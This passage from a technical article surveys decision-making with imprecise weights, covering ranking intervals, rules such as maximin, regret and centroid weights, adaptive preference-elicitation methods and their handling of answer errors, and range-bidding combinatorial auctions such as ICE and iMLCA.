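where the second count includes x itself. When the feasible set is convex, as it is with linear constraints, the option also reaches every rank in between. Rescaling can't alter these intervals, because it never changes the order of the options at any given set of weights.

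With the garden back on the list, the clinic's rank runs from first to third, the sports park's from first to second, and the garden's from second to third. The sports park looks like the safer choice only because the garden, which the council was never going to choose, also beats the clinic at some weights. Without the garden, the clinic and the sports park both run from first to second. So although changing the scales doesn't affect ranking intervals, adding an option can. The intervals also often don't identify a single best option.

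They are more useful for checking a long list. Punkka tested the 2010 Academic Ranking of World Universities, which scores 498 universities on six attributes and combines the scores with fixed weights. The top university stayed in first or second place whatever the weights, but the university in 334th place could come anywhere from 10th to 498th. When Punkka let each weight vary by at most 10% from its official value, that university could still place anywhere from 306th to 371st, so the difference between 334th and 320th means little.

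They also help when the task is to pick several options. In a Finnish exercise, experts had rated 28 ideas for health care innovation on novelty, feasibility and relevance, and the organisers wanted to keep ten. Punkka used no information about the weights. Two ideas were in the top ten under every set of weights, and others were never in it. The organisers could accept those two, drop the ones that never made the top ten, and discuss only the rest.

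### Which rules lose least on average

Researchers compare decision rules by simulation. They invent a person with exact weights, apply each rule using only ranges that contain those weights, and record how much less the chosen option is worth to that person than the best one. Salo and Hämäläinen did this when they developed PRIME, and found that rules based on central values tended to lose the least value.

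The design may have favoured those rules. As Salo and Hämäläinen describe it, the simulation draws true weights evenly from all possible weights, then makes each range by dividing and multiplying the true ratio by the same constant. The true ratio is therefore always the square root of the product of the two bounds, so a rule that uses values near the middle of the range is bound to do well. The result also depends on the assumption that the options' scores are uncorrelated.

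Real ranges may be lopsided, as the bids in Banerjee and Shogren's auctions were. Simulations that placed the true value nearer one end of the range would be a fairer test.

*Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2009) reports an earlier simulation study in which the analyst knew the scores but only the order of the weights, rather than their ranges. The study compared maximin, minimax regret, midpoints and centroid weights. Centroid weights are the average of all the weights that fit the order, so with two attributes and health ranked first, they are 0.75 for health and 0.25 for the other attribute. Centroid weights did best, picking the true best option in 79% to 88% of problems, depending on the number of attributes and options.

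Part of this success also follows from the assumptions. If the true weights are spread evenly over the feasible set, their average is the centroid. By the expected-value formula, the option that is best at the average weights has the highest expected value, so no other rule using the same information could lose less on average. The simulation adds an estimate of how often the choice is wrong.

Sarabando and Dias then hid the scores too, so that the analyst knew only how the options ranked on each attribute. They generated 5,000 random problems for each of nine sizes, from five attributes and five options up to fifteen of each. The centroid approach still found the best option in 71% to 76% of problems. But in one problem its choice was worth 0.54 less than the best option, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a good record over many problems doesn't protect someone who faces a single large decision.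 Its top two options included the best one in at least 89% of problems at every size, so the approach is better for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

Salo and Hämäläinen similarly suggest central weights and narrow ranges for recurring decisions with modest stakes, where errors can average out. When the stakes are high and the uncertainties large, they suggest wider ranges and more cautious rules such as maximin.

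### When to stop asking

If a council can still talk to the resident, asking another question may be better than applying a rule. Salo and Hämäläinen model this decision as a trade-off between the effort of asking and the value lost by making a poor choice.

In their model there are two attributes, and the person has said that the first matters more. Her true ratio of weights is r. There is an option for every pair of scores that satisfies v₁² + v₂² = 1, so a better score on one attribute always means a worse score on the other. She gives an upper bound on the ratio, which is e times too high, and the analyst applies maximax. The analyst then chooses the option that would be best if the upper bound were the true ratio. The value lost is

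loss = [√(1 + r²) − (1 + r²e) / √(1 + r²e²)] / (1 + r).

This is zero only when e is one, meaning that the bound is exact. For a true ratio of two, it works out as follows:

| What the person has said | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Only that the first attribute matters more | 0.079 |
| An upper bound three times too high | 0.033 |
| An upper bound twice too high | 0.018 |
| An upper bound 1.5 times too high | 0.007 |
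| The exact ratio | 0 |

A rough bound removes most of the loss. Going from a bound that is twice too high to the exact ratio saves only another 0.018, and it is probably the hardest part for her. In general, if σ measures how inaccurate her bound is likely to be, the analyst should choose σ to minimise

expected loss(σ) + cost of elicitation(σ).

The cost rises as σ falls. If it rises steeply enough, the best σ is above zero, so stopping at a range is better than eliciting an exact number. At each stage, another question is worth asking only if it reduces the expected loss by at least its cost.

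Salo and Hämäläinen regard this as a way of thinking about the problem rather than a procedure, because working out the probabilities would itself take too much elicitation. The model also assumes that the person cares only about the average loss and is not especially averse to large ones. And the council would have to express the resident's time on the same scale as the value of a clinic.

The council can still roughly estimate the value of asking more questions. If it chooses the clinic now, the most it can lose is 0.10. If every weight in her range is equally likely, it loses 0.02 on average, so even learning her exact weight would gain it no more than that on average. If a gain of 0.02 doesn't justify an afternoon of site visits, the council should choose now. It can also use regret to help decide which question to ask next.

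Applying a rule too early can also be unfair to some options. Suppose two plans both have a true value of 0.6, but the council has studied one less and can only place its value between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.55 to 0.65 for the other. Maximax favours the less-studied plan, and maximin favours the other. Salo and Hämäläinen therefore advise examining all the options equally thoroughly before applying any rule. When there are many options, they suggest starting with ranges wide enough to be almost certainly right, eliminating options only by dominance, and then narrowing the ranges for those that remain.

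### Which rules suit which reading of a range

If the resident has an exact ratio that she finds hard to state, a probability over weights makes sense. It describes how unsure the council is about that ratio, and "60%" is the chance that the clinic is the better option for her, though the council may have poor grounds for the figure. Regret also makes sense, because one of the weights is the true one and she would really suffer the loss at that weight. The stopping model also fits this case, because it assumes that a true ratio exists and that the questions get closer to it.

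If she has no exact ratio, the draws have no hidden fact to represent, so it is hard to say what the 60% is a probability of. The share of weights that favour the clinic still describes the feasible set, but it changes with the scale, as in the fruit basket example. Regret also loses its usual meaning, because choosing the clinic loses her 0.10 under one acceptable weighting and gains her 0.15 under another, and neither figure is her true loss.

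The nurse's cabin is sensible insurance for someone with a hidden ratio, because it does fairly well whatever that ratio is. Someone without a hidden ratio has nothing to insure against, and at every ratio she accepts, either the clinic or the sports park is better than the cabin. She might still want a plan that is decent at all of those ratios. Choosing by maximin would reflect that wish, but she would have to endorse it as a further preference. Otherwise the council can say only that the clinic and the sports park are both acceptable, and pick either.

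If a range summarises how her answers vary from day to day, and the analyst has measured that variation, the 60% is a prediction of how often she would choose the clinic if the council kept asking. It doesn't make the clinic better for her on the days she would choose differently.

### When a group argues about the rule

If several people have to decide together, they may argue for whichever rule favours the option they want. A councillor who wants the sports park can argue for the highest guaranteed value, one who wants the clinic can argue for the smallest regret, and both can sound equally prudent. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that such disputes may become impossible to settle, and recommend agreeing on the rule in advance. Punkka's results imply that the group should fix the scales at the same time, since the clinic has the highest guaranteed value on the longer health scale.

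Salo and Hämäläinen also suggest applying several rules side by side, which would show the councillors that only maximin favours the sports park. They also propose that the group agree on limits instead of a rule, for example that no member should have to give up more than a quarter of the value she would get from her own favourite. The group would then choose the option with the highest total value within those limits.

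## Choosing the next question

If the councillors would rather ask the resident another question than argue about a rule, they should choose it carefully because people tire of answering. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* that surveys usually include about ten comparisons for this reason.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe the usual procedure as a loop:

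1. Start with a feasible set that contains the person's true weights.
2. Use this set to design a query, usually a choice between two options.
3. Record the person's answer.
4. Remove all the weights that disagree with the answer.
5. Stop if the remaining set is small enough. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Each choice cuts the feasible set in two. If the resident prefers the clinic to the sports park, the weight of health must be at least 0.6, so health must matter at least 1.5 times as much as amenity. With only two plans, the council could just ask which one she prefers. The loop is more useful when there are many options, or when the real options are hard to judge as a whole and the analyst can ask about simpler imaginary ones. Vayanos and colleagues had in mind officials in Los Angeles who allocate housing to homeless people. These officials can choose between two policies but find it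 very hard to state all their preferences.

### Narrowing the range or settling the choice

The resident's ratio of health to amenity is between one and three. If the council asks whether health matters at least 1.5 times as much, either answer settles the choice. If it asks about the midpoint, "at least twice as much?", a "yes" selects the clinic but a "no" leaves both plans in contention. Before any further question, the smallest maximum regret (the most value the council could lose by its choice) is 0.10. Here is how much would remain after each answer:

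| Health matters at least… | What the question halves | Maximum regret after "yes" | Maximum regret after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | None of these ranges | 0 | 0 |
| 1.67 times as much | The range of weights | 0 | 0.025 |
| 1.73 times as much | The range of ratios on a logarithmic scale | 0 | 0.034 |
| Twice as much | The range of ratios | 0 | 0.067 |

Unlike the midpoint, the ratio at which the two plans tie is the same on any scale. Asking about 1.5 is best for this decision, even though a "yes" leaves a range from 1.5 to 3, which is wider than the range left by either answer to the midpoint question.

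Narrowing the range still makes sense if the council will use the resident's answers for other decisions, because the options in those decisions may tie at different ratios. A question about a tie can also be hard to answer. If her true ratio is 1.6, she may well say "no" to "at least 1.5 times?" by mistake. But the mistake would do little harm, because at that ratio the clinic is only about 0.015 better.

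### Halving a range, and cutting a set with many dimensions

Bisection means always asking about the midpoint of the current range. After k questions, a range that started with width W has width W/2ᵏ, so five questions reduce the width of the resident's range from 2 to 0.0625. No other set of yes-or-no questions can guarantee a narrower range after five answers.

With several attributes, the feasible set has several dimensions, so an analyst can halve it in many directions. Repeatedly cutting a square in the same direction leaves a thin strip as long as the original square. Polyhedral methods try to avoid this. When every answer is a linear constraint, the feasible set is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues designed questions to shrink this set as fast as possible when there are many weights to learn and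 time for only a few questions.

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, adapted the approach to choices between products. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the analyst finds the set's analytic centre, a point well away from all its sides, and the longest axis of an ellipsoid drawn around it. The analyst then constructs two products that would tie at the centre, so that the answer cuts the set there, roughly at right angles to the longest axis. The two parts should be about the same size, and neither product should be better in every respect, because the analyst would then learn nothing from the answer.

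Toubia and colleagues used the method to help design executive education programmes. In their online survey, 354 people answered questions that each offered four programmes. Such a survey can show how quickly real people's answers shrink the feasible set, but it can't directly show whether the estimates are accurate, because people's true weights are unknown. Toubia and colleagues also ran simulations, varying the accuracy of the answers and how much respondents differed, to find out when adapting the questions to each person is worthwhile.

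Wei and colleagues note that successive cuts in the standard method can be almost parallel, and that nobody had proved that the method always converges to the true weights. In their coordinate-wise method, the analyst finds the smallest ball that encloses the feasible set and plans one cut per dimension, all through the ball's centre and at right angles to each other. The analyst then constructs a question for each cut, in the form of a pair of products. Wei and colleagues prove that each round of cuts reduces the width of the set by at least a fixed proportion. In their numerical experiments with additive values, the method converged about as fast as the standard one.

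The guarantee may not help much in a short interview. With ten attributes whose weights sum to one, the set of possible weights has nine dimensions, so a single round takes nine questions. If the set fills the ball, those nine answers reduce its volume to 1/512 of the original, but reduce the greatest distance between any two points in it by only about 29%.

Cutting near the centre can also waste questions. Suppose the clinic and the sports park are equally quiet and the council knows very little about how much the resident values quiet. With a polyhedral method, the first question may be about quiet because the set is widest in that direction, but her answer can't affect the choice between the two plans.

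### Asking what could change the decision

To reduce regret, the analyst works out the smallest maximum regret that the council could achieve after each answer to each possible question. The analyst scores each question by the higher of its two figures and asks the one with the lowest score. In the table above, that is the question about 1.5.

Going through every possible question takes too long when there are many options. An analyst can save time by comparing the currently recommended option with the rival that would cause the most regret, and asking only about the weights of attributes on which the two differ. If both are equally quiet, for example, the analyst doesn't ask how much quiet matters. This method may miss a better question.

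Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared several procedures for asking questions one at a time and choosing by regret. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, in *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation*, applied the approach to problems such as configuring a product, where the options are combinations of parts. They asked only whether a value is above or below some bound. They proved that one algorithm reduces regret quickly, but in practice simpler heuristics found the best or nearly the best configuration with far fewer questions, so a proof of fast progress in the worst case is a poor guide to which method will need the fewest questions. In *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier and colleagues again found that several methods needed few questions and were fast enough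 to use while a person waits.

### Planning against the worst answers

Vayanos and colleagues choose questions that guarantee a good recommendation even if the answers turn out to be as unhelpful as possible. If S(q, s) is the feasible set left after answer s to question q, their method for asking one question at a time selects the q that maximises

min over answers s of [max over options x of min over w in S(q, s) of V(x, w)].

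The part in square brackets is the value maximin guarantees on the remaining set, and taking the outer minimum means assuming the least helpful answer. A second version minimises maximum regret instead. Planning a whole sequence of questions this way is very hard to compute, so each question is chosen as if it were the last.

In the council's case, the sports park guarantees a value of 0.575 before any question. Asking "at least 1.5 times?" raises the guaranteed value to 0.62, while the midpoint question, "at least twice?", raises it only to 0.60. Even knowing the resident's exact ratio couldn't guarantee more than 0.62, since both plans are worth 0.62 where they tie. Vayanos and colleagues measure progress on a scale where 0 is the guarantee with no questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge. On this scale, the question about 1.5 scores 1 and the midpoint question scores about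 0.56.

They tested the method on randomly generated options and 50 simulated people, some of whom gave inconsistent answers. These are the results after ten questions, averaged over the datasets:

| How the analyst chose the questions | Guaranteed value, worst-off person | Guaranteed value, average | True rank of the recommended option, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust method of Vayanos and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.94 | 4.32 |
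| Ellipsoidal method | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4.00 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral method | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5.73 |
| Polyhedral method | 0.25 | 0.64 | 6.71 |
| Robust method with a limit on wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.59 | 7.82 |
| At random | 0.54 | 0.70 | 7.05 |

The robust method gave by far the best guarantees, as it was designed to. Most of the gain came early, with the guarantee for the worst-off person reaching 0.84 after four questions. But its advantage largely disappeared when the methods were judged by how good the recommended option actually was for the simulated person. On that measure, the ellipsoidal method, a Bayesian approach by Sauré and Vielma, did slightly better after ten questions. An analyst who cares more about the average result than about a guarantee therefore has less reason to prefer the robust method.

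The version based on regret also outperformed the others. Its worst-case regret, averaged over different numbers of questions, was 0.38, compared with 0.77 for random questions and 0.58 for the ellipsoidal method. The best questions depend on whether the goal is to minimise regret or maximise the guaranteed value. In a separate test, choosing questions to minimise regret reduced it from 0.58 to 0.53 but lowered the guaranteed value from 0.84 to 0.75.

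Vayanos and colleagues also studied questionnaires in which every question is fixed in advance, as on a paper form. Ten well-chosen questions guaranteed 0.78, compared with 0.56 for ten random ones. The figure for adaptive questions was 0.91, but it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.78 because it covers only the 50 simulated people, while the 0.78 covers every possible set of answers.

One of their theorems shows how pessimistic this kind of planning can be. If the council can blend its options freely and chooses by guaranteed value, no question improves the guarantee. Suppose a blend of 30% clinic and 70% sports park scores 0.62 on both health and amenity, so it is worth 0.62 at every ratio. Asking the resident can't guarantee more than that, because her ratio might be exactly 1.5. But if her ratio were 3, the clinic would be worth 0.725 to her, and the council would never find out. The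 theorem doesn't apply to regret, which is a reason to use regret when options can be blended.

### When value follows a curve

The questions so far have been about weights, but someone choosing between risky investments may have a curved utility function, in which the first £50 adds more utility than the next £50. The analyst then has to find the shape of the whole curve.

In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) ask people to choose between a sure sum and a lottery that pays either the best or the worst prize. Suppose the prizes are £100 and nothing, with utilities of 1 and 0. Someone who prefers a 75% chance of winning £100 to the sure sum must give that sum a utility of at most 0.75. In the older random utility split method, the analyst picks the sure sum at random. Chen and colleagues instead pick the sum whose utility is most uncertain,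 and set the chance of winning so that either answer halves that uncertainty.

For example, suppose the analyst knows only that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before, and that no pound adds more than twice the average. The utility of £10 is then between 0.1 and 0.2, and the utility of £50 is between 0.5 and 1. Asking about £10 would be a poor use of the person's time. The range is widest at £50, so the first question is whether she would rather have £50 for certain or a 75% chance of £100. If she takes the lottery, the widest ranges are now at about £33 and £67, and the next question could compare £33 for certain with an even chance of £100.

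Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the possible curves converge to the true one as the number of questions grows. In their numerical example, the curves converged much faster with their method than with random splits or a polyhedral method. Their method also did better in an application to automated investment advice.

Wei and colleagues extend their cuts to curves by dividing a curve into straight pieces and treating the rise of each piece as an unknown, like a weight. With a fixed number of pieces, the analyst might misread an answer about a sum in the middle of a piece, where the straight line differs from the true curve. They therefore ask only about sums at the ends of pieces, and add pieces as they go.

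The task is harder under prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and distort probabilities. Someone who turns down a 10% chance of £100 in favour of £5 may care little about the extra money, or may treat 10% as if it were less. Her answer depends on the product of two unknowns, the value she puts on the money and the weight she gives the probability, so it isn't a linear constraint. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) designed four types of questions that do give linear constraints. They use some of these to learn how the person distorts probabilities, then use the results to ask about the value of money. They tested the procedure with synthetic questions, comparing its predictions with a known true preference.

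All three groups measured success by how close their estimates came to a true curve they specified themselves. This is a fair test of the algorithms, but it provides no evidence that real people can answer such questions consistently. Questions built to cut a set in a particular place may involve odd combinations of sums and probabilities, which could make them harder than ordinary choices.

### What happens when an answer is wrong

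Polyhedral methods in their basic form assume that every answer is correct. If the resident has a 10% chance of answering each of the five halving questions wrongly, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that the remaining range still contains her true ratio is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. After ten questions it would be about 0.35.

A 10% error rate is realistic. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice pick the same option about 75% to 85% of the time. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so this corresponds to an error rate of roughly 8% to 15%. The probability that the true value is still in the range after five halvings would be between 0.45 and 0.65.

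Bisection also makes wrong answers hard to detect. Suppose the resident's true ratio is 2.2 but she wrongly says "no" to "at least twice?". If she answers the next four questions correctly, the range narrows to between 1.94 and 2, which looks as precise as a correct result. The council sees no contradiction, because each new question lies within the range that the earlier answers left. The only hint is that all four later answers raise the lower end of the range toward 2.

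The council could check by asking about 2 again. If it asked each question three times and used the majority answer, the survival probability would rise from 0.59 to 0.87, but it could need up to 15 questions instead of five. This works only if the repeated answers are independent, and people may remember what they said. Vayanos and colleagues prevent their program from asking the same question twice because a repeat can't improve the worst-case guarantee, but this also rules out an easy way to detect mistakes.

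### Making room for mistakes

An analyst can allow for errors in the answers when narrowing the range of possible weights. Vayanos and colleagues let each answer be wrong by a small amount of value and set a budget for the total error. If the budget is 0.05 and the resident prefers the clinic, the council concludes that the weight of health is at least 0.55 instead of 0.6. Her answer then no longer settles the choice for certain, because the sports park could still be better by up to 0.05. In one of their suggested settings, the budget also grows with the square root of the number of questions, so early answers can become less informative as the interview goes on.

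This kind of slack allows for small mistakes, but not for a resident misreading a question and picking a much worse plan. Bertsimas and O'Hair's method, the one in the table with a limit on wrong answers, allows a certain number of answers to be wrong by any amount. Suppose the resident's ratio is 2.2 and she answers all five halving questions correctly. If the council trusts all five answers, the range is 2.19 to 2.25. If it allows for one mistake, the range is 2.125 to 2.5, six times as wide.

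A likelihood model makes some weights less probable instead of ruling them out. In the model that Chen and Liu use, the chance that someone chooses option i over option j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)/σ)),

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the options' values to her and σ measures how erratic her answers are. If σ is 0.05 and the clinic is better by 0.10, she chooses it about 88% of the time. If it is better by only 0.02, this falls to about 60%. Chen and Liu estimate the utility curve and σ together, while requiring the curve to rise and never get steeper. They tested the method on a simulated decision-maker. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, similarly added probabilities to the polyhedral method because errors in the original version carry over into later questions.

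With probabilities, the council can see that its decision is often more certain than its range. Suppose it starts by treating every ratio from one to three as equally likely and assumes a 10% error rate. After the five correct answers, the probability that the ratio is between 2.19 and 2.25 is only about 59%, but the probability that the clinic is better is over 99%, because most of the remaining probability is on ratios between 2.25 and 2.5, where the clinic is also better. However, the council needs a starting distribution and a model of how people make mistakes, and it gets an estimate instead of a guarantee.

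Vayanos and colleagues also let people answer that they are indifferent, so that they don't have to make up a preference. But with no slack, indifference between the clinic and the sports park means that the two have exactly the same value, so the resident's ratio must be exactly 1.5. If she only meant that she couldn't decide, the council has replaced her whole range with a single number. It could check by asking again with a slightly better clinic, which she would prefer if she had been truly indifferent. A separate "I can't say" answer would be safer, though an analyst who treats it as giving no information learns nothing from that question.

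### When the preference changes or the formula is wrong

These remedies assume that the person has stable weights and that the analyst combines them with the right formula. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail. In machine learning, active learning means choosing each question based on earlier answers. Moral preferences, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, are a hard case because people may still be working out what they think as they answer.

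Keswani and colleagues describe a study by Boestler and colleagues that gives some evidence of this in real people. Participants compared pairs of kidney patients in ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons each. Many gave the patients' features noticeably different weights from one session to the next, though some of this variation could be error in estimating weights from 60 answers. But the sessions also repeated six comparisons, and for some of these, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, more often when they found the choice difficult.

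Keswani and colleagues then simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. They tested random questions against two active methods, a Bayesian one and one that selects the pair it currently predicts to be closest to a tie. They measured how well each method predicted the simulated person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, averaging over 50 simulated people for each set-up.

In one set of simulations, the person's weights changed partway through. With five features and a change after ten questions, if the person began to ignore all but the most important feature, the Bayesian method was again doing better than random questions within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the interview, and sometimes worse. The active methods had chosen their questions to suit the old weights,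 so their estimates needed more correction after the change.

A method that permanently removes weights would have a worse problem. If the resident first says health matters less than 1.5 times as much as amenity, and later comes to think it matters 2.5 times as much, her later answers cannot bring that ratio back into the feasible set.

The researchers also simulated people who didn't add up weighted features. Some followed rules such as giving priority to patients over 50, some gave a feature more weight when another was present, and some used information that the analyst didn't have. When their answers were far from what a weighted sum would predict, active methods did about as well as random ones. When only a few features interacted, active methods still did better after 30 questions. An approximately correct formula can therefore be good enough, but an analyst should keep some random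 questions to test whether it predicts the answers.

The effect of inconsistent answers depended on their cause. When the simulated people had fixed weights and made mistakes comparing the options, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. When they drew new weights for every question, active methods had almost no advantage. An analyst who only sees someone change her answer can't easily tell these cases apart, but better questions help much only in the first case.

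### When there is no exact value to find

Vayanos and colleagues assume that a person has true weights but doesn't know them, since otherwise she could report them. But if the resident finds every ratio from one to three equally acceptable, five forced answers will still reduce her range to a width of 0.0625, even if she tosses a coin each time, so a narrow range doesn't show that she has an exact value. Some auctions require bidders to narrow their ranges as the bidding goes on.

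Repeating a question provides a better test. Someone with a hidden ratio of 2.2 and a 10% error rate would give the same answer to "at least twice?" on about 82% of repeats, compared with about half for someone who answers at random. But consistent answers don't prove that a person has an exact value, because someone with an imprecise preference may remember her first answer or stick to a habit.

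If the resident says she can't choose, the council can use the loop to find the ends of her range instead. It could ask whether three times as much is definitely too high, then 2.5 times, and so on until she is no longer sure, and then do the same from below. This takes more questions than searching for one number, and the ends may themselves be vague. But if her answers rule out neither the clinic nor the sports park, the council will know that more questions about her weights won't decide between them.

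## Auctions in which bidders state ranges

In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on bundles of goods as well as on single goods. A phone company may value radio licences for two neighbouring regions at more than their separate values combined, and a bid on the pair can reflect that. The auctioneer usually looks for the efficient allocation, the one with the highest total value to the bidders. Ranges can help to find it, but bidders' answers also affect what they win and pay, so the auctioneer has to consider whether bidders have a reason to misstate their ranges.

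### Why exact bids are costly

*Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Parkes, 2006) gives the example of airlines bidding for landing slots. To value even one bundle of slots, an airline has to plan its schedules, marketing and fares around it. *iMLCA* (Lubin, Seuken and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about radio spectrum. Each bundle of licences supports a different business plan, so a company has to work out its profits over several years. It may also need its board's approval to bid close to the full value. With oil-drilling rights, some of the uncertainty may be impossible to resolve before the auction. Bounds are easier to find than exact values because a company can stop some planning software at any point in its calculations and still have a lower and an upper bound.

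There are also far too many bundles for a bidder to value them all. Canada's 2014 spectrum auction had 98 licences, which can form about 3 × 10²⁹ bundles, but each company could submit at most 500 bids.

An auctioneer can often find the efficient allocation without exact values. In one of Parkes's examples, three people value an item at $10, $8 and $6. To choose the winner, the auctioneer only needs to know that the first person values it at $9 or more and the others at $9 or less. Setting the payment can take more information. To charge the winner the second-highest value, as many auctions do, the auctioneer must also learn that this value is exactly $8.

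### How one tightening can settle the winner

*ICE* (Lubin, Juda and colleagues, 2008) presents an exchange in which traders state ranges and narrow them from round to round. A buyer commits to pay up to her lower bound and to refuse any price above her upper bound.

Suppose two phone companies, Arden and Brock, want the same licence. Arden says the licence is worth £70 million to £100 million, and Brock says £50 million to £80 million. The ranges overlap, so either company might value it more. The auctioneer provisionally gives the licence to Arden and announces a price of £70 million. Each company must show whether it would rather have the licence at that price or go without.

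Arden doesn't need to do anything, because its lower bound is already £70 million. Brock's range includes values on both sides of the price, so Brock has to tighten it. If its true value is £65 million, it can lower its upper bound to £70 million. Arden's value is then certain to be at least as high as Brock's, and neither company has had to work out an exact figure. If Brock's true value were £75 million, it would raise its lower bound above £70 million instead, and the auctioneer would try another price.

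Such a requirement is called an activity rule. Without one, bidders would probably wait until the last moment to tighten their ranges so that they could first learn from everyone else's bids, and if they all waited, there would be nothing to learn.

### Measuring the worst-case loss

Before Brock tightens its range, giving Arden the licence might be a mistake. To find out how costly the mistake could be, the ICE design uses a perturbed valuation. For a given allocation, this takes

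- the lower bound for the bundle a bidder gets;
- the upper bound for every other bundle.

These are the least favourable values for the allocation, because they make the chosen bundles worth as little as possible and the alternatives worth as much as possible. Here they put the licence at £70 million for Arden and £80 million for Brock, so the auctioneer could lose at most £10 million of value. More generally,

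efficiency of allocation a ≥ (total of the lower bounds in a) / (highest total of any allocation under the perturbed valuation),

where efficiency is the allocation's true total value as a share of the highest possible total. The guarantee is 70/80, or 87.5%, before Brock tightens its range and 100% afterwards.

Suppose a third company, Cole, gets a different licence whoever wins the first one, and values it at £30 million to £60 million. Cole's licence is worth the same to it in both cases, so the perturbed valuation counts it as £30 million both times. The loss is therefore still at most £10 million, which is the allocation's maximum regret. As with pairwise dominance, the comparison uses the same values on both sides. Subtracting the lowest total with Arden as winner (£100 million) from the highest total with Brock as winner (£140 million) would overstate the possible loss as £40 million,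 because it would count Cole's licence as £30 million in one total and £60 million in the other.

### How iMLCA works

iMLCA combines range bidding with a machine-learning model that chooses which bundles to ask about. It builds on MLCA, an auction with exact bids. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) introduced MLCA and left a full version with bounds to future work.

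The auctioneer first asks each bidder for value ranges for 50 randomly chosen bundles. Bidders can make these ranges as wide as they like and volunteer ranges for other bundles they think are important. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prices, Bids, Values* that random bundles are hard to value when they don't match a bidder's interests. Ranges make this easier, but a company still has to think about combinations of licences it would never want.

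Next, the auctioneer fits a model to each bidder's answers and uses it to predict the bidder's value for every other bundle. Training usually penalizes such a model for missing an exact value, but here it penalizes only predictions outside the stated range. The auctioneer then finds the allocation with the highest total predicted value and asks each bidder about the bundle it would get. If the model has overestimated the value of that bundle, the bidder's answer corrects it. The auctioneer repeats these steps with each bidder left out in turn, because the payments depend on the value the others could have had without that bidder.

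In the same rounds, the auctioneer makes bidders tighten some of their ranges. It assigns each bundle a provisional value between its bounds, finds the best allocation at those values, and sets a price for each licence so that bidders come as close as possible to wanting what they would get. Each bidder must then show that one of its bundles is at least as profitable as all the others, whatever the true values within its ranges. Suppose the auctioneer provisionally gives a company the city bundle (all figures in £ million):

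| Bundle | Stated range | Price | Possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 to 100 | 50 | 10 to 50 |
| Coast | 40 to 70 | 45 | −5 to 25 |
| Islands | 20 to 30 | 25 | −5 to 5 |

The company can leave its range for the islands unchanged, because they can't be as profitable as the city. But it must show whether the city or the coast is more profitable. If it prefers the city, it can raise the city's lower bound to 75, reduce the coast's upper bound to 55, or move both bounds part of the way. It never has to give an exact value for either bundle.

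This rule may not be enough to identify the best allocation. When the value of a bundle differs from the summed values of its licences, there may be no prices for individual licences at which every bidder wants the bundle the auctioneer plans to give it. iMLCA therefore has a convergence phase, in which the auctioneer picks, for each bidder, a few bundles that could still affect the result. In the experiments, the bidder first had to narrow its range for each of these bundles to at most 0.5% of the upper bound, and the tolerance halved with every further round. The phase ends when the perturbed valuation shows no possible loss and the total range for the winning bundles is within 0.5%.

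Finally, the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value at the bidders' lower bounds. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other bidders' total value, also at their lower bounds. If Brock's range is still £50 million to £70 million at the end, Arden pays £50 million, whereas it would have paid £65 million with exact bids. A bidder whose range contains its true value never pays more than its bundle is worth to it.

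The winners end up giving almost exact values for what they win. If Arden's upper bound is £90 million, a range of 0.5% is only £450,000 wide. Lubin and colleagues say that exact values for oil-drilling rights may be impossible to determine, so bidders for those rights might be unable to state such narrow ranges honestly.

### Results in simulated spectrum auctions

Lubin and colleagues tested iMLCA on three simulated spectrum markets. Two have 18 licences and six or seven bidders. The third, modelled on the Canadian auction, has 98 licences and ten bidders. They compared iMLCA with MLCA and with the combinatorial clock auction, which governments use to sell spectrum. In that auction, the auctioneer raises the prices of licences that too many bidders want, and bidders then submit a limited number of exact bids on bundles.

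Each simulated bidder had an exact value for every bundle and gave a range around it, typically as wide as 100 to 200. The table shows averages over 100 auctions in each small market and 50 in the Canadian one. Revenue is a percentage of the highest possible total value.

| Market | Measure | iMLCA (ranges) | MLCA (exact values) | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, simpler | Efficiency | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
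| Small, simpler | Revenue | 58.5% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Small, more complex | Efficiency | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Small, more complex | Revenue | 74.4% | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| Canadian | Efficiency | 96.2% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| Canadian | Revenue | 23.8% | 40.5% | 30.0% |

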